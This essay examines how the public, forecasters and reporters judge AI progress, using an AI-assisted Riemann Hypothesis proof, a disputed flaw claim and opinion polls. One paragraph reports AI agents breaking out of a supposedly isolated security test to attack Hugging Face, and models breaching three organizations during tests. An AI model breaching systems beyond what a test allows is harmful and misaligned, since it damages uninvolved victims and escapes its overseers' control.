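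A single surprise doesn't show that forecasters are poorly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose we thought it equally likely that their 10% was right and that the true chance had been 50%. The proof would raise the probability of the second possibility from 50% to 83%. Even that overstates the evidence against the forecasters, because people remember this forecast for looking wrong.

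The rules for settling a forecast also affect how wrong it was. In the panel's earlier question, a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognized the solution, after its two-year wait, so Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027. Under that rule, a proof released in November 2026 wouldn't count by the end of the year, however quickly computers checked it. A newspaper that reported the 2% as the chance of a mathematical breakthrough would have misled its readers.

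Even so, Tao's guess and the superforecasters' 10% suggest that a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain public misjudgment. People who know a field well may know best how hard its problems are for humans, and that can make them too cautious in predicting what machines can do. Mayland himself warned that tasks humans find extremely hard might be relatively easy for AI.

### News that needed no expertise

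People don't have to understand the Riemann Hypothesis to know that mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, the journalist Jesse Singal says only that the hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, but he treats the proof as a possible milestone because the specialists who checked it are confident it is correct.

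A famous problem is especially informative if people named it as a test in advance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that converts the solar system into computers to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had long treated the problem as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that sceptics could have dismissed earlier results as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that they can't say this about a problem chosen beforehand.

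A non-specialist still can't tell from the name how far the ability extends. Understanding AI suggests that the skills needed for such a proof might not carry over to much besides mathematics and programming, so the same models could struggle to plan a wedding.

Break-ins are even easier to understand. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, during what was supposed to be an isolated security test. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. A victim can confirm that somebody entered its systems, and readers can see why this matters without knowing how the agents did it. They would need a security specialist to tell them how difficult the attack was.

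Public opinion about the pace of AI didn't visibly change after either kind of news. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 65% at the start of June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and 64% in late September, after both the attack and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Different organizations ran the two polls, and even two identical polls of AP-NORC's size could differ by about four points by chance. A small shift might have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. The nearly two thirds of people who already said AI was moving too fast could also have become more alarmed without changing their answer.

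Fear of losing control of AI may have grown without affecting that answer. In a September poll of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of May, only 22% had agreed with the statement, adapted from Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. The two statements are too different to treat the results as a trend.

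Even a clear shift in public opinion in September would have been hard to attribute to mathematics, because a researcher left Anthropic over safety concerns on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Fears that AI could destroy humanity overshadowed the proof within hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A search in early December found no poll taken after the Riemann proof, so its effect on public opinion is unknown.

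On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a self-described physics graduate student claimed online to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the Riemann proof. On 23 November, two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, she repeated that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. Singal reports that accounts with large followings spread her claims, which appealed to people who already thought that AI companies exaggerated.

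Most of her readers couldn't assess the alleged flaw, but they could compare the evidence behind the two claims. The independent computer checks were much better evidence than one person's preprint, even for a reader who distrusts Anthropic. The case supports the view that outsiders can find good grounds for trusting specialists, but it also shows that such grounds don't help people who see only the claim they were hoping for.

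### Whom to ask about AI progress

Journalists can help readers decide how much to trust a result by reporting who has checked it and what they checked. The Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* does this well. It explains that specialists had certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, while nobody outside Buckmaster and Alpöge's team had checked their new Navier–Stokes claim. The two announcements therefore deserve different degrees of confidence, even though they were made on the same day and Alpöge was involved in both. However, the article also repeats Alpöge's joke about 250,000 pages as if it were true.

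A reporter covering a claimed error could ask which definition or step was wrong, then check the answer with a specialist in that exact subject. If two such specialists disagree, the reporter should explain what they disagree about. If one unsupported claim contradicts a result that many people have checked independently, giving the two equal space would mislead readers about the evidence.

Confidence also changes over time. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". In December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relayed a BBC report that researchers were less confident in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof. Dating each judgment and describing who made it would help readers see which is newer and decide how much weight to give each.

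Different questions need different people to answer them.

| Question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| Which AI tools do people use, and what for? | A representative sample of the public |
| Do people want AI development to slow down? | A representative sample of the public |
| Which model do people enjoy using more? | Users who compare both without labels |
| Is a new model better at organic chemistry? | Organic chemists who compare its answers with an older model's without labels |
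| When will AI reach a stated level of ability? | Forecasters with good records, under fixed rules |

Pollsters could learn much more from lay samples by asking what people base their judgments on. The polls described here don't report whether people who think AI is advancing quickly got that impression from their own use, the news or somebody they know. Asking about this would test whether people judge AI progress by what they see for themselves. Pollsters could also ask which tools people have used and whether they paid for them, because an opinion based on last year's free chatbot is very little evidence about the best current model.

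Poll questions about AI's ability should offer "I can't tell" as an answer, since many people have no way of knowing whether AI reasons better than a chemist. They should also name the task and the people AI is being compared with. "Can AI answer chemistry questions as well as someone with a doctorate in chemistry?" would be clearer than a question about reasoning in general. The answers would show how far public belief lags behind test results, but they wouldn't be evidence of how well AI does chemistry. Pollsters also need to repeat the same wording. Quinnipiac's summary of its April 2025 poll includes no question about pace, so it provides no figure to compare with Quinnipiac's 51%.

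Officials have good reason to follow public opinion on what they should do about AI. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and people don't need technical expertise to hold that view. Public estimates of what AI can do are a much worse guide. If superforecasters are right about eight-hour tasks, a rule timed to the public's median of 2037 would take effect nine years late. Superforecasters have been wrong too, so officials would do better to plan for a range of dates and pay specialists to compare old and new models on the tasks officials are responsible for, such as finding security holes in government software.
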